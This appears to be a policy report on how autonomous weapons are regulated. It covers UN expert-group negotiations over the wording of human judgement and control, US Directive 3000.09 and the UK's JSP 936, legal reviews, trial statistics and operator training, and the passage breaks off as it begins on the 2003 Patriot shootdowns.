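| "should" | The measures that give effect to that judgement and control; legal reviews; ensuring that the weapon's capabilities, limitations and effects are understood; countering bias in data, and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough); understandable interfaces, guidance and training |

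Nearly everything that makes up an understanding standard is in the bottom row. A state that fielded an autonomous weapon without training anyone to use it would only have ignored a recommendation. It would not have broken the "must" on design and use either, since a government can take a measure into account and then reject it. In *Box IV* (2026), Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, therefore urged states to turn the Box IV measures into legal rules, and wanted to delete the words "in addition to their legal obligations", which set those measures apart from the law.

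Some of the verbs changed in the final week. According to the transcript for 3 September in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair removed the paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like treaty language, and he thought "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the removal.

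The wording on legal reviews, by contrast, became stronger. The paragraph on reviews used "should" in December, but Türkiye listed it among those containing "must" in a statement that the United Nations transcribed shortly before the adoption. Türkiye said that "must" only reflects obligations a state already has, and that accepting the word does not mean accepting the rule as customary law. The written duty to review new weapons is in Additional Protocol I, to which Türkiye is not a party. On Türkiye's reading, the paragraph therefore requires reviews from Germany, which is a party, but may not require them from Türkiye.

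The chair proposed an opening line for the measures on judgement and control that avoided choosing between mandatory and optional. Norway called the line clever for making the measures neither, according to another United Nations transcript, from an afternoon debate earlier in the week. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" risked turning essential safeguards into options. But Australia could not support wording that required the measures in all circumstances, and Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations.

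The United States denies that IHL requires human control, but it found the word "can" too weak in one place. Its delegate said that people must limit a weapon's effects as the law requires, not merely be able to limit them. The delegate said the rules on attacks always require three measures: using the weapon within a responsible chain of command, assessing its anticipated effects, and limiting harm to civilians. Other measures, such as recalling a weapon, would apply only where feasible.

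### Whether "human" describes both words

The July draft no longer used the adjective "context-appropriate" and covered context in a separate paragraph. Its main phrase was now "human judgement and control", and the draft made clear that this did not mean constant direct human control. In the last week the chair proposed changing the phrase to "control and human judgement", in which "human" grammatically describes only the judgement.

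Israel supported the change, arguing that treating "human judgement and control" as a single concept encourages people to read it as ongoing human control while the weapon operates. In Israel's view, people may exercise judgement through the weapon's design, its operating limits and the planning of the mission. The United Kingdom supported the change for a different reason. It argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that keep a weapon lawful, and that the judgement the law requires is the part that must remain human.

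Pakistan answered that only people could exercise control. They set the target profile, limit the area and duration, and keep the ability to switch the weapon off. If the text attached "human" only to judgement, readers might infer that a machine could control itself. Sri Lanka feared that if control became a purely technical matter, it would be harder to hold a commander responsible for a machine's failure. Human Rights Watch (2026) also urged the group to link "human" to both "judgement" and "control".

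The United Kingdom is right that some control mechanisms are not human, such as a timer that disables a munition after an hour. Pakistan is also right, because somebody has to choose the hour, and the United Kingdom would have given up very little by accepting the word "human". The dispute makes more sense as one about legal consequences. "Human control" was the slogan of those who wanted a new rule, and some governments did not want to sign a text in which the phrase might be read as creating one. Australia said openly that it regards control and human judgement as a means of complying with IHL, not as a distinct obligation.

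The chair, the United States and Türkiye all described the final elements with the reversed phrase, so "human" no longer qualifies both words. The adopted report still addresses who exercises control elsewhere in the text. According to the preparatory meeting's transcript, France said the report reaffirms that humans exercise control over autonomous systems, and Italy noted that they may do so directly or indirectly. Even so, a government that wants to present an automatic safeguard as "control" will find that easier with the new phrase than with the one from December.

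### Whether a judgement before launch is enough

A less conspicuous disagreement, over the chair's proposal, matters more to a commander. The proposal allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine", from the attack's anticipated effects, that the weapon's use will comply with IHL.

Pakistan objected to the word "provided" because a state could satisfy the paragraph by deciding in good faith before launch that an attack would be lawful, even if it could not constrain the weapon afterwards. That decision would replace control instead of guiding it. Ireland proposed that people should also remain able to give effect to their judgement throughout the system's operation.

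A commander might check a stretch of coast, expect no civilians there and launch a munition that searches it for three hours. Half an hour later, a fishing fleet sails in. On the reading Pakistan feared, the commander has already met the requirement in the chair's proposal, even if no order can reach the munition. Ireland's proposal would require the army to have some means of acting on the news.

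Singapore replied that Ireland's wording seemed to demand constant human control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy, and that nobody can intervene meaningfully when an air-defence system has seconds to stop an incoming threat. Finland added that every weapon reaches a point after which no person can abort the attack, although an autonomous weapon's own software might still be able to.

Norway thought that these objections misread the proposal. It argued that when the law requires a judgement, people must be able to apply the result at that moment. It pointed to the duty of constant care in Article 57, which may require reassessment when circumstances change. This largely answers Singapore's example, because the law does not expect a new judgement in the few seconds before a missile hits a ship. The point about reassessment applies more strongly to the munition over the coast, where there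 is plenty of time for circumstances to change.

Pakistan also identified how this position differs from the American one. The United States accepted that people should give effect to their judgements, including through measures taken before use. Pakistan said that if this only means acting with care, a diligent commander has met the obligation whatever the system could do. The obligation would then set a standard of conduct without requiring the capacity to act. The United States also proposed measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, or to monitor the weapon and intervene, but only "to the extent feasible". An army that buys a munition with no communications link could then argue that recalling it was never feasible.

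Israel went furthest in the other direction. It wanted to drop the reference to people determining that an attack will be lawful, because readers might think it requires a human decision about each specific use. Israel argued that the law prescribes an outcome, not a process for reaching it. That view is hard to reconcile with Article 57 of the Protocol, which assigns decisions to people, though Israel has not joined the Protocol. The United Kingdom noted in the same debate that the article requires judgements about expected effects and military advantage.

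Two academic observers, Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, gave the most direct statement of an understanding standard that afternoon. They suggested that the people who plan or order an attack "must be able to anticipate" what the weapon will do in the prevailing circumstances. This wording would have required that knowledge of the same people who have duties under Article 57.

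### From "are understood" to "can be understood"

On 3 September the chair presented another change as a small amendment. The December text asked states to ensure that a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects "are understood". According to the unofficial transcript, the chair said that nobody can easily guarantee understanding, so the aim in the new text would be a weapon that "can be understood". Summarising the adopted report a week later, he said the measures for reducing risk were based on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances "can be understood".

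His reason is fair. A government can write a manual, run a course and set an exam, but it cannot guarantee what an officer will remember months later. If the duty is to ensure that people understand, a state may fail it despite doing everything in its power.

But the amendment also changes what the duty is about. The December wording, "are understood", concerns what people actually know, whereas the September wording, "can be understood", concerns the weapon and the preparation around it. Suppose an army tests a munition thoroughly and writes an excellent manual, but the captain who launches the munition has never opened the manual and doesn't understand the weapon. The state has then fallen short under the December wording, but it may have done everything the September wording requires, since the captain could have understood the munition by reading the manual.

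A weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict fails both versions. If "can be understood" means understood by users, so does a weapon whose developers found its weaknesses in testing but kept the results from the army that uses it.

That last condition is uncertain. The December text did not say who had to understand the weapon, although its references to training operators and the chain of command made the answer fairly obvious. The amended verb makes this omission more serious, because an engineer with a laboratory and two months can understand many things that a company commander cannot. A sensible reading would require that the people who will use the weapon can understand it with the training and time they actually have. Otherwise, a complicated weapon could satisfy the clause as long as its manufacturer understood it.

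An outsider judging compliance would find it difficult to prove what a particular commander knew, but easier to examine whether a weapon is understandable. Before anyone uses the weapon in war, an examiner could, for instance, give the manual and test results to a group of trained officers and compare their predictions with what the weapon does in trials.

The practical loss is limited because the amendment leaves the captain's own duties under Article 57 unchanged. But it gives a better defence to an army that never checked whether the captain had read the manual. Another weakness is that the clause was a recommendation in December, and the chair, though he spoke of a "requirement", did not present the amendment as strengthening it. France welcomed the adopted report but listed the technical characteristics of testing and evaluation among the elements still missing from it. Without them,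 each state decides for itself how much testing is enough to show that people can understand a weapon.

### Where governments and campaigners stand

No speaker in the transcribed debates asked for a person to approve every engagement. Belgium had originally wanted "meaningful human control" and regarded "human judgement and control" as a compromise, but even it accepted that people need not exercise control directly.

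Sri Lanka came nearest to calling for human approval of each attack. It called the word "indirectly" a legal loophole that would let machines carry out attacks without real-time human supervision. But a supervisor who can stop an attack is different from one who must approve it first. Sri Lanka also said that it understood the practical side of exercising control in real operations.

The December text mentioned limiting the number of engagements a weapon may undertake autonomously, but the chair's later proposal left this out. Nigeria, Norway, the ICRC and others wanted it restored. Norway explained that a weapon would need some form of reauthorisation once it reached the limit. A limit of one would amount to approving each engagement, while a limit of twenty would restrict the mission as a whole. The draft gave no figure, so whoever planned the attack would have chosen it.

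The governments most reluctant to accept new rules differed on human control. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the report creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control at every phase of use. It also did not want the group's work to become the basis for a binding instrument. Russia called human control important for ensuring compliance with IHL, but insisted that each state should decide on the forms and methods of control. It saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and thought that autonomous weapons could improve compliance. Under the Russian position, a government could accept human control in principle and still approve any practice its own army adopts.

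China wanted strong language on human control but few specific measures. It regarded human control as the central issue, with human judgement as part of it, and supported restoring the July wording. But it objected to listing limits on the scale, duration and area of a weapon's operation, and wanted to keep only the reference to types of targets. It also objected to the word "responsible" in "responsible chain of command" as subjective.

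The United States took almost the opposite position. It resisted any suggestion that human control is a legal requirement, but accepted that the anticipated effects must be assessed in every case. That assessment requires knowing how the weapon behaves. The American list therefore gives more support to a standard based on commanders' understanding than the Chinese phrase does, even though China's language sounds closer to what campaigners want.

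Austria argued that humans must always remain in control, and that without legal clarity there would be a "myriad of national approaches". Belgium also wanted a treaty, but worried about a loophole in the draft. The text allowed substantial changes to a weapon's mission parameters if "a human" authorised them, and Belgium pointed out that this person might work for the manufacturer. It proposed specifying that the changes be authorised by a human operating the system.

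The ICRC told the group that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. It considered all the measures in the draft necessary, though their details would vary. It also wanted autonomous weapons to be used only against objects that are military by nature. A tank remains a military objective wherever it drives, but a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be carrying schoolchildren by the afternoon, when the commander's information is out of date.

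Human Rights Watch also asked the group to retain the points that only a human can change a weapon's targets and mission parameters and that users can deactivate or neutralise it. Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the March session that there can be no meaningful responsibility without meaningful human control. It welcomed the Box V paragraph containing the measures on interfaces, guidance and training. These demands would not rule out a weapon that selects its own targets under strict conditions, though Stop Killer Robots also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

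### The Review Conference and the General Assembly

The group's report recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met from 16 to 21 November 2026, consider and endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. By August, more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to a briefing by Stop Killer Robots (2026).

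At the preparatory meeting in September, Austria said that another mandate only to deliberate would not resolve the outstanding issues. India preferred to keep deliberating and wanted states to compare how they were applying the agreed elements. The United States asked for several years, more meeting time, and subgroups on particular legal and technical questions.

The conference gave the GGE two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument on autonomous weapons. The parties put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework until the drafting is finished, when the group is to make a recommendation. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented an agreement to negotiate a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland,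 Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had led the call for a binding protocol, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it.

This goes somewhat further than the previous mandate, because the group will now work on an instrument and not only on elements of one. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called it a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that there was no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots criticised the decision as diluted. Both the praise and the criticism are reasonable, because the group has a more definite task, but a state that dislikes the result can still refuse to make it binding or block it.

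The legal form will determine whether the clause on understanding ever binds anyone, and several substantive questions also remain open. France's list of unfinished work included legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. The United States also named reviews of modifications as needing more time. Both subjects directly affect what commanders know. If a software update changes which vehicles a munition attacks, and nobody reviews the update, the commander's training no longer matches how the weapon works.

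States can also pursue the issue in the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a resolution that set up consultations on autonomous weapons in New York, with 3 against and 15 abstentions. More than 150 states supported another resolution in 2025, but the United States joined Russia and a few others in voting against it. These resolutions do not bind states, but a majority could use the Assembly to start treaty negotiations.

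India, South Korea and South Africa warned in September against splitting the work between forums. South Korea was concerned that rules need the participation of all major states to be effective. Supporters of a treaty can reply that the consensus rule has given those states the power to delay one for more than ten years. A treaty negotiated by a majority could contain a firm duty to ensure that commanders understand their weapons, but, like the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, it would bind only the states that joined.

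## Reviewing, designing and testing a weapon so that its users can understand it

The Geneva texts leave each state to decide how to design and test autonomous weapons, so the detailed requirements are in national rules. The United States has had such a rule since 2012. The 2023 version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), binds the whole department and is close to a working example of the understanding standard. It covers the design, testing and use of autonomous weapons, whether or not they contain AI, but not mines, cyber capabilities or unarmed vehicles.

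### What Directive 3000.09 requires and whether it is current

The directive's central requirement is that these weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the phrase has lacked a clear definition. Its practical meaning comes mostly from the accompanying requirements for testing, interfaces, training and approval.

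The directive does not require a person to approve each engagement. It counts a weapon as autonomous if the weapon needs no operator after activation, and it sets out how officials may authorise such weapons. That procedure would make little sense if an operator had to consent to every engagement. Officials must check that the design leaves room for judgement in the "planning and employment processes", so judgement exercised before launch counts. The weapon must break off or obtain further operator input only if it cannot keep an engagement within the time, area and other limits that the commander intended.

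Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the 2015 definition of meaningful human control, was a Pentagon official when the department reissued the directive. He told reporters that the directive prohibits no particular weapon and does not cover early research (Breaking Defense, 2023). Lawfare notes that many people, including some inside the department, have misread it as a ban. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the department was serious about having procedures, but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

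The 2023 text may no longer be current. It was the latest version in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), but in June President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The deadline was 3 September, so anyone who has to comply can check the department's website for a later version. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Project Maven, thought three months was enough for modest changes but not for a sweeping rewrite, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*.

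The directive is also only department policy, so a later secretary can change it. A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June 2026 would write the review procedure into statute. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft would also require weapons to record the data and logic behind target selection, and would set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

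### Stating what the weapon is for

Work before fielding should start with a written statement of the weapon's intended use. For the munition that searches a coast for enemy radars, the statement would list the radar types it may attack, the surroundings and weather it must operate in, the maximum mission length, and the expected countermeasures. It should also list exclusions, such as busy ports. Lawyers then review the intended use, testers reproduce the listed conditions, and instructors teach the limits. Directive 3000.09 effectively requires such a statement, since an approval covers particular missions, environments, targets and enemy countermeasures.

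Somebody also has to decide how much error is acceptable. Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, but the directive gives no figure. A requirement that a weapon "rarely attacks civilian radars" can't be tested until "rarely" is replaced with a number, such as fewer than one in 1,000 of the civilian radars it detects, and testing to that standard would be expensive.

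The statement must also identify the whole system. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that people still apply the directive mainly to the drone or munition, even though the software that coordinates many drones may select the targets. It proposes that the definition name such software explicitly. Just Security argued in July 2026 for tighter definitions but against a wholesale overhaul. The CSIS proposal makes sense for testing, because a hundred trials of one drone are little help in predicting how the coordinating software will distribute targets among fifty.

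A buyer needs a contract that gives it test data, documentation of the training data, and the right to run its own trials. In December 2025 the GAO, the audit agency of the United States Congress, recommended that testers help shape acquisition strategies, including plans for access to digital twins, which are computer models that mirror a real system. The department agreed but had not finished acting on the recommendation by March 2026. The White House memorandum adds the condition that no company may materially modify an AI system on which forces depend without the government's knowledge and approval. Without that condition, a supplier could change a system so that the commander's understanding of it was no longer accurate.

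A reviewer can judge this step from a signed and dated statement of requirements with measurable error limits. The date lets the reviewer check that the project did not rewrite its requirements after the trials, which can make almost any result look like a success.

### The weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary, the state need consider only the weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but its Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a completed one before fielding.

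A lawyer can review a new rifle without learning much about its mechanism, but Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* argues that reviewing an autonomous weapon requires scrutiny of its design choices. For example, a weapon trained on unrepresentative images of military trucks may systematically misidentify trucks, which is a problem under the principle of distinction. The article recommends involving lawyers from the beginning, because otherwise engineers settle legal questions, such as the threshold for a match, by default.

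A legal review will often find a weapon lawful only under certain conditions. A munition may be lawful against warships on the open sea but unlawful against vehicles on a road that civilians use. The manual and the planning software must state these conditions, or the review will not help the commander. Because Article 36 also covers acquisition, a state that buys the munition abroad must reach its own conclusion, which will be difficult if the seller withholds the test results.

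To check whether a weapon was reviewed, one can look for a legal opinion that identifies the software version, the intended use, the test reports the lawyers relied on, and any conditions on use. An opinion written before any realistic testing may be a proper preliminary review, but it cannot show that anyone reviewed the weapon soldiers eventually received.

### What operators see and what they learn

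Directive 3000.09 requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, with transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. An interface can meet this requirement by showing which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. This matters a great deal for an air-defence battery with both a manual and an automatic mode, whose crew could otherwise wait for a request to fire that the system will not make.

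Just Security warns that poor interface design can overload operators or bias them towards a particular decision, and that hiding uncertainty makes their power to intervene largely symbolic. For the coastal munition, a useful display would show the loaded target profile, the boundary of the search area, the time remaining, and whether the communications link still works. It would also distinguish a strong match from a borderline one.

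Testers can measure whether people understand the display. They can recruit soldiers who had no part in the design, stop a simulated mission at awkward moments, and ask them what the weapon will do next and how to prevent it. The record should contain what the soldiers predicted, what the weapon did, and what the designers changed afterwards. A satisfaction survey is not a substitute, since people may like a display that misleads them.

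The phrase "trained operators" is too loose, because with a long enough course, operators can learn to understand nearly any interface in a classroom. Tests should therefore use operators with the same training that ordinary crews will get, working under the fatigue and time pressure those crews will face. Commanders may never see the operator's screen, so they need planning tools that show where the weapon could strike and what else in that area resembles its target.

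The directive's training clauses treat operators and commanders unequally. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities and in the doctrine and tactics for using it. This clause does not mention commanders, although most of the duties in Article 57 fall on them. The services must also establish training that ensures "operators and commanders understand the functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of the system's autonomy in realistic conditions. Before fielding, senior officials verify that both groups are using adequate training and doctrine for this purpose. These requirements for both groups go further than the Geneva wording, under which a weapon "can be understood".

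### Reliable, predictable, traceable, explainable

Four words recur in rules on military AI, and people often use them almost interchangeably. The definition of reliability below comes from the White House. The other three are working definitions suited to the tasks of users and reviewers.

| Property | Meaning | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | Failure counts from tests in those conditions |
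| Predictability | Its users can foresee what it will do in a given situation | Users' predictions, written down beforehand and compared with what happens |
| Traceability | A reviewer can follow a result back to the data, software version and human decisions behind it | Logs, version history, documentation of data and design |
| Explainability | Someone can give the actual reasons for a particular output in terms a person can follow | Experiments that change the supposed reason and check whether the output changes |

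A reliable system can be opaque. Suppose an image-recognition program, trained on many thousands of photographs, identifies tanks correctly in every trial. It may still be impossible to tell whether the program responds to the turret or to the churned mud that tanks leave behind. Trials on soft ground would not reveal the difference, but a program that relied on the mud would do worse once the ground froze.

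An explainable weapon can also be unreliable. A munition might, for example, strike any vehicle that is longer than six metres and has a hot engine. Any soldier could explain each strike, including mistaken strikes on buses. Because the munition is also fairly predictable, a commander could still use it lawfully in a desert where reconnaissance has found only tanks. A commander with the more accurate but opaque weapon would know less about where it is safe to use.

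Traceability is also distinct, since a perfect log may show that version 4.2 classified a bus as a tank but not why. Directive 3000.09 requires that "relevant personnel" be able to inspect, audit and explain a weapon's technologies and data sources, to a degree that fits the possible consequences. Those personnel could be engineers. A commander most needs predictability, and the other three properties matter to the commander mainly as a basis for predicting what the weapon will do.

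### What 300 clean trials prove

Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures, including analysis of unanticipated behaviour. It sets no minimum number of trials, but a simple calculation shows how much can be learned from a given number of them.

Suppose testers expose the coastal munition to 300 civilian ship radars, one at a time, and it attacks none of them. Its true failure rate may be zero, but a munition that attacks one such radar in 200 would also pass this test about 22 per cent of the time. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5 per cent:

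(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which for small *p* gives roughly *p* = 3/*n*

With 300 trials, the bound is 3 divided by 300, or 1 per cent. A munition with a higher rate would pass the test less than one time in twenty.

| Test result | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| No failures in 30 trials | 9.5% |
| No failures in 300 trials | 1.0% |
| One failure in 300 trials | 1.6% |
| No failures in 3,000 trials | 0.1% |

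One failure raises the bound by more than half, so a team that discards a single bad run as a "sensor fault" makes the weapon look considerably more reliable than the full results show. Even a failure rate of 1 per cent may not be low. If the munition detects 100 civilian radars during a campaign, that rate gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one wrongful strike.

The trials must also be independent. If testers make thirty runs past each of only ten ships, they may learn only that the munition handles those ten ships correctly. In the worst case, all runs past the same ship must have the same outcome, so the test amounts to ten trials and the bound is about 26 per cent.

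The figure applies only to the conditions tested, in the proportions tested. Suppose a fifth of the radars on the next mission are on a mountainous coast where nobody has tried the munition. The trials support an upper bound of 1 per cent on the failure rate for the other four-fifths, but no bound for the new fifth. On the trial results alone, the overall failure rate could be as high as about 21 per cent. The real rate is probably far lower, but only knowledge of how the sensor works and how mountains reflect radio waves can justify that belief. Explanations help people judge whether old results apply in a new place, which is a practical reason to want an explainable weapon.

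The bound also assumes that the trials resemble a random sample of what the weapon will meet. An enemy breaks that assumption by finding a signal that fools the weapon and repeating it. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre recounts how eight US marines tried to reach a robot that engineers had trained to detect people. Some somersaulted towards it, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The system detected none of them. More trials with people walking normally would have improved its score without revealing the weakness. Testers need a separate team whose job is to defeat the weapon, and a reviewer should ask how long that team had and how much it knew about the design.

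The bound also lapses if the weapon continues to learn after fielding, because its new failure rate may be better or worse.

The test record should list every trial, including aborted ones, with the software version and the conditions, and should separate live trials from simulated ones. As Just Security points out, no testing regime can predict every outcome against an enemy who adapts, so commanders need to know the risk of failure under specific conditions. A single overall score for the weapon gives them very little information about that risk.

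### Approval, exemptions and waivers

Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless an exemption applies. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must do so before fielding.

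At the first review, these officials verify, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgement, accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and comes with adequate test plans. At the second, they check that the interface, doctrine and training have been shown to work, that the weapon performs under realistic conditions, and that there is a system for monitoring it in service.

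Whether a weapon needs this review depends on its use as well as its technology.

| Weapon and use | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Loitering munition that searches a coast for radars to attack | Yes |
| Supervised gun that automatically defends a crewed ship against missiles | No, because it defends the ship against urgent attacks and fires only at objects |
| Automatic gun that fires at people who approach a base | Yes, because the exemption for local defence covers only objects |
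| Homing missile fired at a target the operator has selected | No, because it is semi-autonomous |
| Autonomous jammer that disables equipment without physical force | No, because the effect is non-lethal and non-kinetic |

The exemptions fit the record of these weapons reasonably well, since armed forces know supervised defence against missiles better than any other use. They remove only the senior review, so the duties on testing, training and legal review still apply. The department's guidance must require projects to document why an exemption applies. Commanders may not move a weapon from an exempt use to another use without approval.

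The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not define the phrase or set a time limit on the waiver. As written, the waiver clause covers only the provisions on senior review, so the services would still have to test the weapon and have lawyers examine it. Someone judging compliance should look for two dated approvals, a documented exemption or a signed waiver. They should also check the test results that the official had when signing, because a signature alone is weak evidence.

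### When the software changes

Under Directive 3000.09, a modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. This covers a munition whose code is unchanged but which the army now wants to use in towns. The directive does not define "substantially". A working group of officials advises on whether a weapon needs review, but only when a service or agency asks.

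Smaller changes still require testing to confirm that critical safety features work as before. If an update gives the weapon a new operating state, such as a new search mode, testers must examine how it behaves in that state. If an update changes how the weapon moves between states, the whole system may need a new operational test.

The directive also requires tests, before fielding, to show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A fault that kills civilians should not wait a year for a repair, but a hurried repair can introduce another fault. Automated simulation helps, and the directive calls for it wherever feasible. But if engineers keep adjusting the software until it passes the same 300 scenarios, those scenarios are no longer an independent test, so each important update also needs some trials that the developers have never seen.

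It is best to treat learning in the field as a change of algorithm, with the same consequences. The simplest way to comply is to let a weapon collect data during missions but have engineers retrain it at a base, test the new version and only then release it. A reviewer can check this from a version history that shows what changed, which tests the engineers repeated, who decided whether a new legal or senior review was necessary, and whether the manual and training (the subject of the next section) changed too.

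### The British rule

The United Kingdom's JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, governs "dependable" AI throughout defence, including software with no connection to weapons, whereas the American directive also covers autonomous weapons that contain no AI. JSP 936 puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. One of them, "understanding", requires that the relevant people appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers build in the means to make this possible.

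This states the understanding standard more explicitly than anything in the American text, and it likewise includes no general duty to approve each engagement. The main parts of British defence must appoint senior officers responsible for AI. The American rule names the officials who must approve an autonomous weapon and specifies what they must verify, so an auditor can ask more definite questions. The United Kingdom is a party to Additional Protocol I, so the treaty requires it to review its weapons, while the United States does so as a matter of policy.

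### How testing works in practice

Recent audits suggest that the American rules are weaker in practice than on paper. The Pentagon's office for operational testing sets standards for realistic trials and approves the test plans of major programmes. In May 2025 the secretary of defense ordered it to cut staff. The GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its list. Staff told the auditors that they had more programmes to follow, some in fields they did not know, and that this increased the risk of weapons reaching soldiers with undocumented shortcomings.

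The list had held between 237 and 266 programmes from fiscal year 2021 to 2024, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Some programmes left it for ordinary reasons, such as completed tests or cancellation, and the auditors identified a risk but no case of a defective weapon in service. The risk is still serious under a standard that requires commanders to understand their weapons, because they cannot plan around a weakness that nobody has documented.

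Staff also worried that the services might use a faster purchasing route, known as the middle tier of acquisition, to avoid some operational tests. Directive 3000.09 requires testing however a weapon is bought, but the test office approves test plans only for major programmes and others under its oversight. A cheap drone bought in large numbers could therefore be tested under a plan that only its own service has checked. The Arms Control Association notes that the Senate committee's draft would give the office more work on autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

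A second GAO report, from October 2026, examined ten Pentagon AI projects, including tools that identify targets. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) recounts that officials on six projects had identified risks in operational use. Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Assessments are meant to find risks, so the six projects that found them are not necessarily the worrying ones. The uncertainty about monitoring is more troubling, because without monitoring the department may not notice that a weapon is operating outside the conditions in which it was tested.

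Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued in January 2026 that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment", according to NPR. Shanahan, who also wants speed, told Breaking Defense that speed without proper testing is "a catastrophe waiting to happen".

### Reviews that outsiders cannot see

All the records described so far may be secret. Article 36 does not require states to publish their reviews, and only a minority have disclosed that they have a review procedure. The government that wants the weapon also appoints the lawyers, sets the acceptable error rate and decides whether the tests were good enough, so critics can fairly object that this is self-certification. The American senior review is also hard to check from outside. As of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through it, according to a Congressional Research Service report that Lawfare cites. Outsiders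 could not tell whether there had been nothing to review or the results were secret.

Governments have a good reason for some of this secrecy. If a navy published the signals that its munition misidentifies as enemy radar, an enemy could use them to make decoys. This justifies withholding particular weaknesses and thresholds, but states could still tell the public what questions a review must answer, how independent the testers are, and whether a review took place. None of that would help an enemy.

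The best available check on the secret part is a reviewer with a security clearance who does not report to the weapon's sponsors. The GAO's reports show that such auditors can examine secret programmes and publish criticism without exposing the technology, but also that their recommendations may not be carried out. The department accepted the October AI report's two recommendations, on oversight responsibilities and understaffing, but had carried out neither when NPR asked about a week later. That was too soon to expect much, but the report also recorded that the responsible-AI division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, and that the department was unlikely to fill the rest.

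## Training commanders and operators and checking what they know

Directive 3000.09's rule on certifying operators' training sets no exam, pass mark or expiry date. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 states had endorsed by October 2024, is no more specific. It says states should train personnel so that they "sufficiently understand" what these systems can and cannot do (quoted in Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). A government cannot show that it has met either rule until it decides what each person must know and how to check that they know it.

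### What each role must know

| Role | What the person must know | A task that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | The conditions in which the weapon works, its typical errors, and the effects to expect | Given a map, a weather forecast and the test results, predict where the weapon will strike and what it might hit by mistake |
| Operator | Its modes, what each warning means, how to shut it down, and what it does if the link fails | On a simulator, notice that the weapon has changed mode and stop it in time |
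| Legal adviser | What the tests covered, what they left out, and the conditions attached to the legal review | Given a mission plan, identify the parts that fall outside the tests |

For the coastal munition, the commander must know about the risk to harbour radars. The operator can know less about harbours but must know the screen thoroughly. The legal adviser's training is the easiest to neglect. If a report lists 300 clean trials, the lawyer should ask how many took place near a working port, because the total alone can be falsely reassuring.

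### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people.

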